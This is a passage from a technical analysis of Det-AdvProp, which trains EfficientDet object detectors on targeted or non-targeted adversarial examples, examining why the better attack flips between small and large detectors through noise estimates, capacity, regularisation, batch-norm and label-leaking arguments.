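Chen and colleagues also broke down Det-AdvProp's gains by type of corruption. Detectors trained with it beat ordinary ones on all 15 types. The gains were largest on random noise (4.36 mAP for Gaussian noise) and tended to grow with severity. Noise alters pixels all over an image, much as FGSM does, so adversarial training may help most against it. A user whose images more often contain fog or motion blur should expect a smaller gain than the COCO-C average. The breakdown doesn't compare targeted and non-targeted attacks,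 so it doesn't establish whether the non-targeted lead also comes mainly from noise.

The best choice depends on the goal of training only for D1 and D2. Suppose a trainer expects a mix of clean and damaged photographs and weights the mAP on each kind by its share of the mix. (This is only a rough guide, because mAP on a mixed set is not exactly the average of two mAPs.) For D1, choosing non-targeted examples lowers mAP by 0.4 on clean images and raises it by 0.5 on damaged ones, so they are the better choice if more than about 44% of the photographs are damaged. For D2 the break-even point is 50%. Whatever the mix, D0 does better with targeted examples, and D3, D4 and D5 do better with non-targeted ones.

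### Could the differences be chance?

The two versions differ by 0.2 to 0.7 mAP on clean images, and Chen and colleagues report only one run for each detector and method. A network trained twice with different random seeds won't score exactly the same, so the worse method can score higher in a single pair of runs.

Experiments on other detectors give an idea of how much scores vary between training runs. *Order Matters* (2026) reports standard deviations of 0.06 to 0.15 mAP for four COCO detectors with ResNet-50 backbones, each trained three times. *Context-Guided Semantic Alignment for Feature Fusion Networks* (2026) reports a standard deviation of 0.04 over eight seeds for RT-DETR R18, a small detector.

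A difference between two runs varies more than either run alone, by a factor of about 1.4. At the high end of these estimates, it would have a standard deviation of 0.21:

| Detector | Gap in clean mAP | Gap in standard deviations, if runs vary by 0.15 | If runs vary by 0.06 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| D0 | 0.7 | 3.3 | 8.2 |
| D1, D2 and D3 | 0.4 | 1.9 | 4.7 |
| D4 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 2.4 |
| D5 | 0.3 | 1.4 | 3.5 |

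A gap of two standard deviations or more would be fairly unlikely to arise by chance. D0's larger gain from targeted examples looks reliable on either estimate. D4's larger gain from non-targeted examples does not, and rounding weakens it further, since a published gap of 0.2 could be anything from 0.1 to 0.3. D1 and D2 lost 0.1 mAP with non-targeted training, which is also well within the noise, so it is safer to say that non-targeted examples failed to help these two detectors than that they did harm.

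The six results are stronger evidence together than individually. Non-targeted training trails targeted training by an average of 0.5 mAP on the three smaller detectors and leads by an average of 0.3 on the three larger ones, a swing of 0.8. If runs vary by 0.15, that swing has a standard deviation of about 0.17, so chance alone would very rarely produce it. However, the split into two groups of three came after the results were known, which makes any pattern look more convincing than it is. The noise estimates also come from detectors trained without attacks. Det-AdvProp adds random starting points for FGSM and, in the targeted version, random classes, so its scores could vary more. Even if they varied twice as much, the swing would still be more than two standard deviations.

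The choice of test images is another source of error. *LVIS* (2019), which introduced a dataset with many more classes than COCO, includes significance tests on two models that scored 20.0 and 20.5. The difference was only just significant at the usual 5% level. Scores on COCO seem to depend less on the choice of images. Tan and colleagues scored the six ordinary EfficientDets on the validation images and on a separate set of 20,000 test images, where all six scored 0.2 to 0.4 higher. Changing the images therefore moved the gap between any two of these detectors by at most 0.2. The gap between two versions of the same detector may move less, because they probably make more similar mistakes than D0 and D5 do, but the two versions of D4 are only 0.2 apart.

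Scores for small objects are much noisier than overall mAP. In the RT-DETR experiment, their standard deviation was 0.49, about twelve times that of overall mAP. Chen and colleagues report that Det-AdvProp changed D1's score on small objects by −0.6 and D2's by +1.9, although both detectors used targeted examples and gained 0.3 overall. D1's drop could easily be noise, and figures like these are not a reliable basis for deciding which attack suits small objects.

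### How the choice of attack affects the headline results

Outside the direct comparison, Chen and colleagues used the attack that gave the higher clean accuracy at each size, which was targeted for D0 to D2 and non-targeted for D3 to D5 in their main results. They chose it using the same validation images on which they reported clean accuracy. Picking the better of two runs this way slightly exaggerates the benefit of Det-AdvProp, because one run will sometimes score higher by chance. It doesn't bias the comparison between the two attacks, since the paper reports both scores.

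The main COCO-C results are harder to interpret because both the attack and the detector size change between D2 and D3, where the gain rises from 0.9 to 2.0 mAP. With non-targeted examples throughout, the gains for D0 through D5 are 0.7, 1.7, 1.3, 2.0, 2.7 and 2.3 mAP. Larger detectors still tend to gain more, but the jump from D2 to D3 is smaller.

Chen and colleagues also tested the detectors on VOC photographs without further training. Det-AdvProp raised mAP by 0.2 to 0.4 on the three smaller detectors and by 0.5 to 0.8 on the three larger ones. These results also include only the version with the better clean COCO score, so they can't show whether the preferred attack changes with detector size on VOC.

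At least some of the ordinary baselines may be the models published by Tan and colleagues. Their clean scores match the published ones to the decimal at all six sizes, even though Tan and colleagues trained with batches of 128 images and Chen and colleagues describe batches of 256. Six new training runs would be unlikely to reproduce every score so exactly. If the baselines are the published models, part of the small gains and losses against ordinary training could come from the different batch size. The gap between targeted and non-targeted training doesn't depend on the baselines.

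In *COCO-O*, an outside team (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested one of the released models on 6,782 images they had collected of COCO's object classes in unfamiliar settings and styles, including sketches, tattoos, cartoons and bad weather. Det-AdvProp raised D1 from 22.0 to 22.9 mAP on these images, so the robustness benefit extends beyond artificial corruption, at least for this detector. But Mao and colleagues measured the model's clean mAP at 40.8, 0.3 above the best D1 score in the comparison of attacks. That difference is as large as D1's whole gain from targeted examples. It may come from additional training with AutoAugment, which Chen and colleagues also tried in combination with Det-AdvProp.

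### The comparison at equal computation

Chen and colleagues ran the 900-epoch test of ordinary training, which matches Det-AdvProp's computation, on D1 as well as D3. They also report other forms of training for these two sizes, which allows a wider comparison of a small detector with a larger one:

| Training | D1, COCO | D3, COCO | D1, COCO-C | D3, COCO-C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary, 300 epochs | 40.2 | 46.8 | 24.4 | 28.8 |
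| Ordinary, 900 epochs | 40.3 | 47.0 | 24.4 | 28.8 |
| RandAugment | 39.5 | 47.0 | 25.1 | 29.7 |
| Adversarial training, budget 1 | 38.0 | 45.3 | 24.7 | 29.9 |
| Det-AdvProp, targeted | 40.5 | 47.2 | 25.6 | 30.1 |
| Det-AdvProp, non-targeted | 40.1 | 47.6 | 26.1 | 30.8 |

On clean images, the targeted version beats 900 epochs of ordinary training by only 0.2 mAP for both detectors, which could be noise. The non-targeted version is 0.2 mAP worse for D1 and 0.6 mAP better for D3, so only its gain on D3 is clearly larger than the gain from extra training. The gains on corrupted images are more reliable, because the extra epochs did not improve those results.

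RandAugment, which involves no attack, also lowered D1's clean score and slightly raised D3's. Adversarial training without separate batch norms lowered D1's by 2.2 mAP and D3's by 1.5. The smaller detector therefore responded worse to other demanding kinds of training too, and its poor result with non-targeted examples may have little to do with the lack of a target class.

All the Det-AdvProp runs lasted 300 epochs, and the best attack for a small detector could depend on training length. Tan and colleagues found that training length changed the effect of randomly rescaling the training images. A wide range, from a tenth of the original size to twice the size, lowered accuracy in 30-epoch training but raised it in 300-epoch training. If non-targeted examples also need longer training to improve accuracy, they might become the better choice for D1 and D2 after 900 epochs. The equal-compute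 test doesn't settle this, because only ordinary training got the longer schedule.

The starting point matters as well. Without a backbone pretrained on ImageNet, the gains of Det-AdvProp over ordinary training were much larger:

| Gain in clean mAP | D0 | D1 | D2 | D3 | D4 | D5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| With pretraining | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Without pretraining | 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.1 | 1.6 | 1.7 |

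Chen and colleagues kept their other settings the same, so D0 to D2 presumably used targeted examples again. D2 gained six times as much without pretraining as with it, although its size was the same. They don't report comparing the two attacks on detectors trained from scratch, so for those detectors the better choice of attack might switch at a different size, or not at all.

### What else changes at D3?

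From D2 to D3, the input grows from 768 to 896 pixels a side, the backbone moves up one size, and the layers that combine the feature grids become wider and more numerous. All of these also grow from D0 to D1 and from D1 to D2, but the same attack works better at all three sizes.

The depth of the class and box branches follows a different pattern. Tan and colleagues set it with the formula

$$D_{box} = D_{class} = 3 + \lfloor \phi/3 \rfloor$$

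where $\phi$ is the number in the detector's name and the brackets mean rounding down. D0, D1 and D2 therefore have three layers in each branch, and D3, D4 and D5 have four. This divides the six detectors exactly where the preferred attack flips. It could be a coincidence, but it would fit a sudden change better than the parameter count does. One way to check would be to give D2 four-layer branches, leave the rest of the network alone, and train it with both attacks.

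Chen and colleagues also changed hardware at the same point, training D0 to D2 on 32 Google TPU cores and D3 to D5 on 128. This is unlikely to matter, because they synchronised batch normalisation across the cores, so its statistics came from 256 images in every case.

Resolution is harder to rule out as the reason the better attack changes with detector size. Training the fixed-resolution versions of D1 to D6 from Tan and colleagues with each attack would help separate the effect of resolution from that of network capacity. If the same attack were better for all six, resolution would be the more likely cause.

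### RetinaNet and the meaning of "size"

Chen and colleagues also tried Det-AdvProp on a detector from outside the family, RetinaNet with a ResNet-50 backbone, using non-targeted examples with a budget of 1. RetinaNet's clean mAP rose from 35.6 to 36.1, and its COCO-C score rose from 17.8 to 19.7.

Whether this fits the EfficientDet pattern depends on how one measures size. In the table, RetinaNet's parameters, multiply-adds and input size are for the version that Tan and colleagues tested:

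| Detector | Parameters | Multiply-adds per image | Input side, pixels | Ordinary clean mAP | Change with non-targeted examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| D0 | 3.9 million | 2.5 billion | 512 | 34.3 | −0.3 |
| D1 | 6.6 million | 6.1 billion | 640 | 40.2 | −0.1 |
| D3 | 12 million | 25 billion | 896 | 46.8 | +0.8 |
| D5 | 34 million | 135 billion | 1280 | 51.3 | +0.5 |
| RetinaNet, ResNet-50 | 34 million | 97 billion | 640 | 35.6 | +0.5 |

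RetinaNet has as many parameters as D5 and needs more computation than D4, but its accuracy lies between that of D0 and D1. Non-targeted examples should therefore help it if the better attack depends on parameters or computation, but not if it depends on accuracy. They did help, which is modest evidence that the pattern follows a network's capacity rather than its accuracy. However, Chen and colleagues report no targeted run on RetinaNet. Targeted examples might have raised its accuracy by more than the 0.5 gained from non-targeted ones, which would place it with the small detectors.

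RetinaNet's accuracy also depends heavily on how it was trained. The baseline of 35.6 on COCO and 17.8 on COCO-C matches the result Michaelis and colleagues published in 2019 for a downloaded model. Mao and colleagues list the same design at 36.5, and Tan and colleagues raised it from the usual 37.0 to 39.2 with longer training. This spread of 3.6 mAP is about seven times the 0.5 that Det-AdvProp added to the weakest version, and that gain might shrink or vanish on the strongest. Chen and colleagues expected larger gains from RetinaNets with bigger backbones but report no test of this.

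Parameter counts are not a reliable common scale across designs either, because a detector with far fewer parameters can be much more accurate. Tan and colleagues converted a RetinaNet into an EfficientDet in two steps while keeping RetinaNet's training settings. Replacing the ResNet-50 backbone with EfficientNet-B3 cut the parameters from 34 million to 21 million and raised mAP from 37.0 to 40.3. Replacing the layers that combine the feature grids cut the parameters further, to 12 million, and raised mAP to 44.4. Training all three detectors with both attacks would show whether the preferred attack changes as the parameter count falls and accuracy rises. The EfficientDet family can't be used to test this because its parameter count and accuracy rise together from D0 to D5.

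## Why would small and large detectors benefit from different attacks?

Chen and colleagues attribute their result to attack strength. They argue that non-targeted examples are closer to the worst case within the budget and therefore regularise a detector more strongly, which helps a large detector but can be too much for a small one. This is the only explanation with a fairly direct test on detectors, because Chen and colleagues also trained with larger budgets. The arguments about network capacity and about the distance between clean and adversarial images come mostly from work on classifiers.

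### Are non-targeted examples simply stronger?

Both kinds of example have the same budget, so "stronger" here means that an example raises the loss on the correct labels by more. If strength is all that matters, targeted examples with a larger budget should have the same effect as non-targeted ones with a budget of 1. These are the clean mAP scores:

| Detector | Ordinary training | Targeted, budget 1 | Targeted, budget 2 | Targeted, budget 3 | Non-targeted, budget 1 |
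| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| D0 | 34.3 | 34.7 | 34.2 | 34.1 | 34.0 |
| D1 | 40.2 | 40.5 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 40.1 |
| D2 | 43.5 | 43.8 | 43.5 | 43.4 | 43.4 |
| D3 | 46.8 | 47.2 | 47.2 | 47.1 | 47.6 |
| D4 | 49.3 | 49.6 | 49.7 | 49.5 | 49.8 |
| D5 | 51.3 | 51.5 | 51.7 | 51.6 | 51.8 |

For the three smallest detectors, the benefit of targeted examples disappears as soon as the budget reaches 2. At a budget of 3, their scores with targeted examples are within 0.1 mAP of their scores with non-targeted ones. The target class itself therefore doesn't seem to have helped them. D4 and D5 did best with a targeted budget of 2, which brought them within 0.1 mAP of their non-targeted scores.

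Targeted examples with a budget of 2 come within 0.2 mAP of non-targeted examples with a budget of 1 on every detector except D3. With equal budgets, the average gap between the two attacks changes by 0.8 mAP from the small detectors to the large ones. With a targeted budget of 2, it changes by less than 0.3 mAP, which could be chance if training runs vary by 0.15 mAP.

D3 doesn't fit this pattern. It reached 47.6 only with the full method, which chooses between two altered copies. Its targeted scores were 47.2, 47.2 and 47.1, so a larger budget brought it no closer to 47.6. Non-targeted attacks on the classification loss, the localization loss or their sum also left it at 47.1 or 47.2. Either choosing between copies helps D3 far more than it helps D4 and D5, or the 47.6 came from a lucky run.

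A short calculation shows how an exchange rate of two to one could arise. Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss on the correct labels. If the loss is linear, a non-targeted FGSM step raises it by $\epsilon \sum_i |g_i|$. A targeted step moves each pixel value equally far, but takes its signs from a different gradient. If those signs also raise the loss on the correct labels for pixel values that carry a share $p$ of the total $\sum_i |g_i|$, the increase is

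$$\epsilon \, (2p - 1) \sum_i |g_i|$$

A targeted step of 2 matches a non-targeted step of 1 when $2(2p-1) = 1$, which gives $p = 0.75$. Chen and colleagues don't report how much either attack raised the loss, but anyone with a trained detector could measure $p$.

The effect on accuracy can't depend only on the size of the pixel changes. When Chen and colleagues gave false labels only to the anchors on objects, even a budget of 5 left the detector about as accurate as ordinary training did. With false labels on every anchor, a budget of 1 raised D0's mAP by 0.4, and increasing the budget to 2 lowered it again by 0.5.

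Two further experiments would test the strength explanation more strictly. The first would train D0, D1 and D2 on non-targeted examples with a budget of 0.5. Image files can't store half a step, but the network accepts decimal pixel values, so this budget is possible in training. If strength alone explains the difference, these detectors should gain about as much as they did from targeted examples. The second would score the detectors trained with larger targeted budgets on COCO-C, where non-targeted examples had the clearer lead. Chen and colleagues report only clean scores for those runs.

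### Do small networks lack the capacity?

If small detectors do better with weaker examples, one reason may be that fitting adversarial images takes a larger network. Mądry and colleagues explain this geometrically. Suppose a straight line separates two groups of points, and an attacker can move each point anywhere within a small square around it. The line may cut through some of the squares. A boundary that avoids them all then has to bend, and a small network may be unable to produce such a curve.

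They tested this on handwritten digits, starting with a tiny convolutional network and repeatedly doubling its size. The small networks could learn the task from clean images, but when trained on PGD images, they gave every digit the same label. The attack could change each pixel by up to about 77 on the 0 to 255 scale, so this is an extreme case.

The results of Xie and colleagues on ImageNet classifiers are closer to the detector experiments, because their AdvProp method is the basis of Det-AdvProp. They trained each EfficientNet with four attack strengths, taking more PGD steps as the budget grew:

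| Classifier | Ordinary training | Budget 1 | Budget 2 | Budget 3 | Budget 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| B0 | 77.3% | 77.6% | 77.4% | 77.3% | 77.1% |
| B1 | 79.2% | 79.6% | 79.4% | 79.4% | 79.2% |
| B3 | 81.7% | 81.8% | 81.9% | 81.9% | 81.8% |
| B5 | 83.7% | 84.3% | 84.3% | 84.3% | 84.3% |
| B7 | 84.5% | 85.0% | 85.0% | 85.1% | 85.2% |

The smallest network did best with the weakest attack and the largest with the strongest. Xie and colleagues suggest that small networks lack the capacity to learn effectively from strong adversarial examples. The trend is gradual. The attack budget made no difference for B5, and the strongest attack's advantage for B7 was only 0.2 points.

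The table also has a result that counts against the capacity explanation. AdvProp, which has a non-targeted objective, raised B0's accuracy by 0.3 points with a budget of 1. D0 uses B0 as its backbone, but non-targeted examples with the same budget lowered its mAP by 0.3. B0 can evidently learn from such examples, at least when trained to classify whole images.

Something about detection must make the same attack budget harder for the network to handle. One possible reason is resolution, since D0 takes images of 512 by 512 pixels and B0 takes 224 by 224, which gives an attacker on D0 about five times as many values to change. By the linear argument of Goodfellow and colleagues, the same budget could then do much more damage. Detection may also take up more of the network's capacity, because the network has to find boxes as well as classes. The classifiers also started from random weights,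 while D0 started from a pretrained backbone.

Larger EfficientNets also take larger images, but the ResNets that Xie and colleagues tested differ in depth and not in resolution. AdvProp raised the ResNets' accuracy by 0.4 points with 50 layers, 0.6 with 101, and 0.8 with 152 and 200. A deeper network can therefore gain more from adversarial examples without taking larger images. This is probably the best evidence that capacity matters, but it comes from classifiers and a single kind of attack.

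*Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) reports a similar result for Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier. Training it on a mix of clean images and one-step adversarial examples targeted at the least-likely class lowered its accuracy on clean images by 0.8 percentage points. When the model had two more blocks of layers, the drop was 0.6 points.

Training only on adversarial images makes the demand for capacity clearer. Xie and Yuille (2019), in *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, trained much deeper ResNets than usual on 30-step PGD images with a budget of 16, each targeted at a random class:

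| Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under a 2,000-step attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-152 | 62.1% | 42.2% |
| ResNet-200 | 63.5% | 43.8% |
| ResNet-338 | 65.4% | 44.6% |
| ResNet-518 | 66.7% | 46.2% |
| ResNet-638 | 67.2% | 46.7% |

With ordinary training, going from 152 layers to 338 improved accuracy by only 0.5 points, and depth beyond 200 layers added almost nothing. Adversarial training was still benefiting from added depth at 638 layers. All these attacks were targeted, so non-targeted examples aren't the only ones that require more capacity. The need for capacity seems to come from the strength of the attack, which is consistent with the detectors' results under larger targeted budgets.

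A small network may also fail because of how it is trained. *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training* (2020) argues that small models often have parameter settings that would make them robust, but that training with a constant budget doesn't find them. Part of the evidence is that researchers have obtained small robust models by training large ones and then removing most of their connections, which is called pruning. The paper proposes raising the budget gradually during training.

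Det-AdvProp keeps its budget constant, so it would be easy to try raising the budget slowly from 0 to 1 on D0. If non-targeted examples then helped, the obstacle would be optimisation rather than capacity.

Recent work on size and robustness doesn't resolve this. *Bigger Is Safer* (2026) studies in-context learning, where a model picks up a task from examples in its input. In a synthetic task, the number of extra examples a model needed under attack grew with the square of the perturbation size, but more slowly for larger models. The experiment compared five model capacities with eight random seeds each, so it is more systematic than the detector study. But it concerns examples that a model reads after training, not the images it trains on.

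*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compares many vision models and finds that attack success falls by about 13 percentage points for every tenfold increase in parameters. That average mostly covers random perturbations, masks and standard sets of altered images, so it is little evidence about gradient attacks and no evidence about training on them. Ordinary EfficientDets don't show a similar advantage, since the larger D5 kept a slightly smaller share of its mAP under corruption than D0 did.

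### Do large detectors need more regularisation?

Regularisation should help a large network that overfits its training images but harm a small one that underfits them. Kurakin and colleagues offer this as a reason why adversarial training lowered clean accuracy on ImageNet but had raised it in earlier studies. When there are few labelled images, overfitting is the main problem, and adversarial examples help by reducing it. On ImageNet, models still make many errors on the training set, and adversarial examples may add more errors there than they prevent on new images.

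Some of the evidence comes from detectors. AutoAugment, which involves no attack, changed the clean mAP of D0, D1 and D2 by +0.1, −0.1 and 0.0, and raised that of D3, D4 and D5 by 0.2 each. These differences are tiny, but the split between D2 and D3 is the same as for non-targeted examples. RandAugment also lowered D1's score and raised D3's. When Chen and colleagues combined AutoAugment with Det-AdvProp, the largest detectors gained at least 1.0 mAP over ordinary training, so using one strong regulariser did not stop them from benefiting from another.

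AutoAugment raised the accuracy of all eight EfficientNet classifiers by 0.4 to 0.7 points, with no trend by size. Without AutoAugment, AdvProp with a budget of 4 raised accuracy by only 0.2 to 0.4 points for B0 to B4, but by 0.8 or 0.9 for B5 to B7. The effect of size therefore seems specific to adversarial images for classifiers, while for detectors it may apply to demanding training in general.

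Another test is to train the detector without a pretrained backbone. It has the same number of parameters but must learn everything from COCO's 118,000 images, so it should overfit more.

| | D0 | D1 | D2 | D3 | D4 | D5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary, pretrained | 34.3 | 40.2 | 43.5 | 46.8 | 49.3 | 51.3 |
| Ordinary, from scratch | 33.4 | 36.6 | 38.2 | 41.7 | 44.6 | 46.5 |
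| Det-AdvProp, from scratch | 33.9 | 37.9 | 40.0 | 43.8 | 46.2 | 48.2 |
| Share of the lost mAP recovered | 56% | 36% | 34% | 41% | 34% | 35% |

D2 gained 1.8 mAP from Det-AdvProp when trained from scratch, so it doesn't simply lack the capacity to learn from adversarial images. Skipping pretraining lowered the mAP of D1 to D5 by between 3.6 and 5.3 points, and Det-AdvProp recovered about a third of that loss at each size. The benefit seems to depend more on how much the detector still has to learn from COCO than on its size.

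This evidence has two weaknesses. D0, D1 and D2 presumably trained on the gentler targeted examples, so the table doesn't show how they would perform if trained from scratch on non-targeted ones. The two kinds of training also use different amounts of computation. Extra epochs hardly helped the pretrained detectors, but they might help much more when a detector starts from random weights, and Chen and colleagues report no 900-epoch run from scratch.

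The single-class experiments with D3 are consistent with the regularisation account. Trucks, with 6,377 training images, gained 0.6 mAP, between the 3.3 for the rarer donuts and the 0.3 for the far more common people. However, the experiments covered only three classes, which also differ in object size and difficulty, and included no small detector. If regularisation explains the gains, even D1 should benefit from non-targeted examples when trained on only the 1,585 donut images.

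The most direct evidence would be each detector's mAP on its training images. If non-targeted examples lower D0's mAP on both training and validation images, they are making it underfit. If they narrow the gap between D5's training and validation mAP, they are preventing overfitting. Chen and colleagues suspect that underfitting explains the poor clean scores of the version with three batch norms, but they don't report training scores.

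### How far apart are clean and adversarial images?

Xie and colleagues add a different idea, which concerns how well one network can handle two kinds of image. They scored all eight EfficientNets, not just B3, on clean images with each batch norm, and read the accuracy lost with the auxiliary one as a measure of how far apart the two kinds of image are inside the network:

| Classifier | Accuracy lost with the auxiliary batch norm, in points |
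| --- | --- |
| B0 | 3.4 |
| B1 | 3.3 |
| B2 | 3.3 |
| B3 | 3.2 |
| B4 | 2.8 |
| B5 | 2.2 |
| B6 | 2.1 |
| B7 | 1.9 |

They suggest that a large network represents clean and adversarial images similarly, so what it learns from one kind carries over to the other, while a small network represents them more differently. Separate batch norms also matter less as networks grow. AdvProp, which uses them, beat training on a mix of both kinds of image with a single batch norm by 0.9 points for B0 but only 0.1 for B7. Even with a single batch norm, training on the mix raised B7's accuracy 0.6 points above ordinary training.

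But size alone isn't enough for this. ResNet-200 still lost 1.4 points with a single batch norm, and Xie and colleagues conclude that the network's design also matters.

Later experiments cast doubt on whether distance is the right word for what the two batch norms measure. The auxiliary batch norm duplicates the learned scale and shift as well as the statistics. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Dual BN In Hybrid Adversarial Training*, duplicated them one at a time. They trained ResNet-18 on a mix of clean and adversarial CIFAR-10 images with a budget of 8. The table gives clean accuracy with the clean set of values in use, and accuracy under AutoAttack with the adversarial set:

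| What the network keeps separate | Clean images | AutoAttack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 88.1% | 7.0% |
| Statistics only | 89.2% | 43.0% |
| Scale and shift only | 94.7% | 44.6% |
| Both | 94.9% | 46.2% |

Nearly all the improvement on clean images came from the separate scale and shift. *Revisiting adapters with adversarial training* (2022) had already shown that training ResNet-50 on ImageNet without separate statistics can match AdvProp.

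Zhang and colleagues also compared the two sets of statistics and found that they almost coincided when computed with the same scale and shift. Xie and Yuille's plots for ResNet-152 had shown a clear difference, but each set came from layers with its own scale and shift. In an ordinary network with a perturbation budget of 16, adversarial images were no further from clean ones than images with random noise of the same size. Yet the noise lowered accuracy only from 94.0% to 86.6%, while the attack lowered it to zero.

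They propose instead that the network learns two tasks, accuracy on clean images and resistance to attack, which compete for the same parameters. If so, the gap may shrink from B0 to B7 because a large network has enough features to do both tasks with nearly the same settings, while a small one has to compromise. The distance explanation would then be a version of the capacity explanation.

Det-AdvProp's budget of 1 is another reason to doubt that distance matters much for it. Xie and Yuille found that sharing one batch norm was a serious problem with a budget of 16 but not with 8, and they suggest that smaller perturbations leave the two kinds of image closer together. With a budget of 1, they should be closer still. Repeating Xie and colleagues' test on detectors would only require scoring D0 to D5 with the auxiliary batch norm after each kind of training. It would show whether non-targeted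 examples leave a wider gap than targeted ones, which no experiment on classifiers establishes.

### Do the false objects teach the detector something?

Targeted training raised clean mAP by 0.2 to 0.4 at every detector size. This gain may come from the images altered to produce false objects on background, which Chen and colleagues suspect contain useful features. A detector that trains on these images with the correct labels is trained not to mistake background for objects.

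If that is what it learns, it should make fewer false detections on background. Chen and colleagues ran a relevant error analysis with a tool called TIDE. TIDE estimates how much correcting all of a detector's errors of one kind would raise its average precision, so a lower figure means that those errors reduce precision less.

| Change in the cost of each error | D0 | D1 | D2 | D3 | D4 | D5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
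| Detections on background | −0.06 | +0.03 | +0.29 | −0.18 | +0.18 | +0.17 |
| Wrong class | −0.34 | −0.15 | −0.14 | −0.02 | −0.17 | −0.13 |
| Missed objects | −0.15 | −0.09 | −0.19 | −0.20 | −0.08 | −0.28 |

The accuracy lost to background errors did not fall consistently, and for D0, D1 and D2, which presumably trained on targeted examples, it rose by an average of 0.09. The accuracy lost to wrong classes and missed objects fell at every size. This counts against the idea that targeted training mainly teaches a detector to reject false objects, although all six detectors had also trained with AutoAugment, which could have masked the effect.

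The labels' content also explains little of the difference between small and large detectors. If false objects were especially useful to small detectors, targeted examples with a larger budget should have kept some advantage over non-targeted ones, but the advantage was almost gone at a budget of 2.

### Can a detector read the answer from the perturbation?

Non-targeted training has a possible flaw unrelated to attack strength. FGSM uses the correct label to compute a perturbation, so the perturbation contains information about that label. During training, a network may learn to infer the label from the perturbation instead of learning to resist the attack. Kurakin and colleagues discovered this in Inception v3 and called it label leaking.

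The sign was that a network trained on FGSM images classified 88.7% of FGSM images correctly, with a budget of 8, but only 76.6% of clean images. A network trained and tested on examples targeted at the least-likely class did not show this effect, scoring 77.3% on clean images and 73.4% on adversarial ones.

They then compared several ways of making the training images, using half clean and half altered images in each batch. The figures are from a relatively early point in training:

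| Altered images in training | Clean images | FGSM images, budget 8 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 76.8% | 37.9% |
| FGSM, correct label | 74.9% | 85.3% |
| FGSM, label predicted by the network | 76.4% | 40.9% |
| One step towards a random class | 76.4% | 76.5% |
| One step towards the least-likely class | 76.3% | 76.2% |
| Random noise | 76.5% | 35.0% |

Non-targeted examples made with the correct label lowered clean accuracy by 1.9 points, while those targeted at a random class lowered it by 0.4. The difference is well outside the margin of error from sampling 50,000 test images. It is also in the same direction as the result for small detectors, and strength may not be the reason for it in this network.

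The version with predicted labels suggests why. It is identical to ordinary FGSM when the network classifies an image correctly, so the two differ only on misclassified images, where ordinary FGSM uses the correct label that the network failed to predict. Yet clean accuracy was 1.5 points higher with predicted labels.

A detector could be especially prone to this because the focal loss makes hard anchors dominate a non-targeted attack, so the perturbation would contain the most information about the anchors where the detector's predictions are uncertain. If D0 learned to use that information, it would lower its loss on adversarial images without getting better at detecting dogs. Random target classes reveal much less about the correct ones, but they may not prevent the problem completely. *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports label leaking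 even when the attacks in training didn't use the true labels, and argues that any network trained on one-step examples can show it.

Leaking is unlikely to be the main cause of the size pattern. Kurakin and colleagues used budgets of up to 16, while Chen and colleagues used a budget of 1. Mądry and colleagues found that FGSM is a reasonable attack to train on when the budget is small, because it then finds nearly the same images as PGD. Leaking also disappeared when Kurakin and colleagues used iterative attacks, yet Chen and colleagues got almost the same results from multi-step attacks as from FGSM. That comparison isn't decisive, because with a budget of 1 the two attacks may produce almost the same perturbation and so leak equally. It is harder to reconcile leaking with the gains that D3, D4 and D5 made from non-targeted examples, since a larger network should learn to exploit the leak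 more easily.

Chen and colleagues don't report their detectors' accuracy on FGSM images with the auxiliary batch norm. If it exceeded clean accuracy, that would reveal leaking. Another test would be to use Kurakin and colleagues' remedy, which computes the non-targeted attack from the detector's own confident predictions instead of the correct labels. If D0, D1 and D2 then gained as much as they did from targeted examples, leaking would explain better than strength why non-targeted examples failed to help them.

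## Does the pattern carry over to other detectors and to defence against attackers?

Chen and colleagues tested their detectors on ordinary photographs, damaged copies of them and VOC photographs, but not on images altered by an attacker. They call the gains on damaged and VOC images "robustness", a term that is easy to mistake for resistance to attack. Their results don't show whether a small detector that has to withstand attackers should also train on targeted examples.

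Their training budgets of 1 to 3 were also well below the standard attack budget of 8. If a detector behaves roughly linearly, a budget of 8 moves its output about eight times as far as a budget of 1.

The closest thing to a defence in the paper is ordinary adversarial training by Zhang and Wang's method, which lowered clean mAP by 2.2 for D1 and 1.5 for D3. Chen and colleagues conclude that Det-AdvProp is better for both accuracy and robustness, but they again measured robustness on COCO-C. The adversarially trained detectors might resist attackers better than Det-AdvProp ones, because they don't switch to a different batch norm after training.

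D1 lost 5.5% of its clean mAP and D3 lost 3.2%. This fits the idea that small networks have more trouble with adversarial images, but it comes from only two detectors and only non-targeted attacks.

### Training on one attack and facing the other

Winter and colleagues trained detectors for defence with both kinds of attack. They took a YOLOv3 and a Faster R-CNN that had already learned COCO and fine-tuned them on VOC images altered once in advance, not at every training step. Some of these images came from EBAD, the targeted attack that changes predicted classes, and others from OSFD, the non-targeted attack that distorts internal features. These are the mAP scores for YOLOv3 at an IoU threshold of 0.5:

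| YOLOv3 fine-tuned on | Clean | EBAD, budget 10 | EBAD, budget 50 | OSFD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing (original detector) | 75.8 | 22.0 | 18.1 | 6.6 |
| Clean VOC images | 75.8 | 48.7 | 28.1 | 8.3 |
| EBAD, budget 10 | 75.4 | 70.1 | 39.3 | 36.9 |
| EBAD, budget 50 | 68.7 | 70.0 | 66.0 | 49.4 |
| OSFD | 73.5 | 73.6 | 53.5 | 69.1 |
| 75% OSFD, 25% EBAD at budget 50 | 73.0 | 73.5 | 64.8 | 68.9 |
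| 25% OSFD, 75% EBAD at budget 50 | 70.8 | 71.9 | 66.2 | 65.5 |

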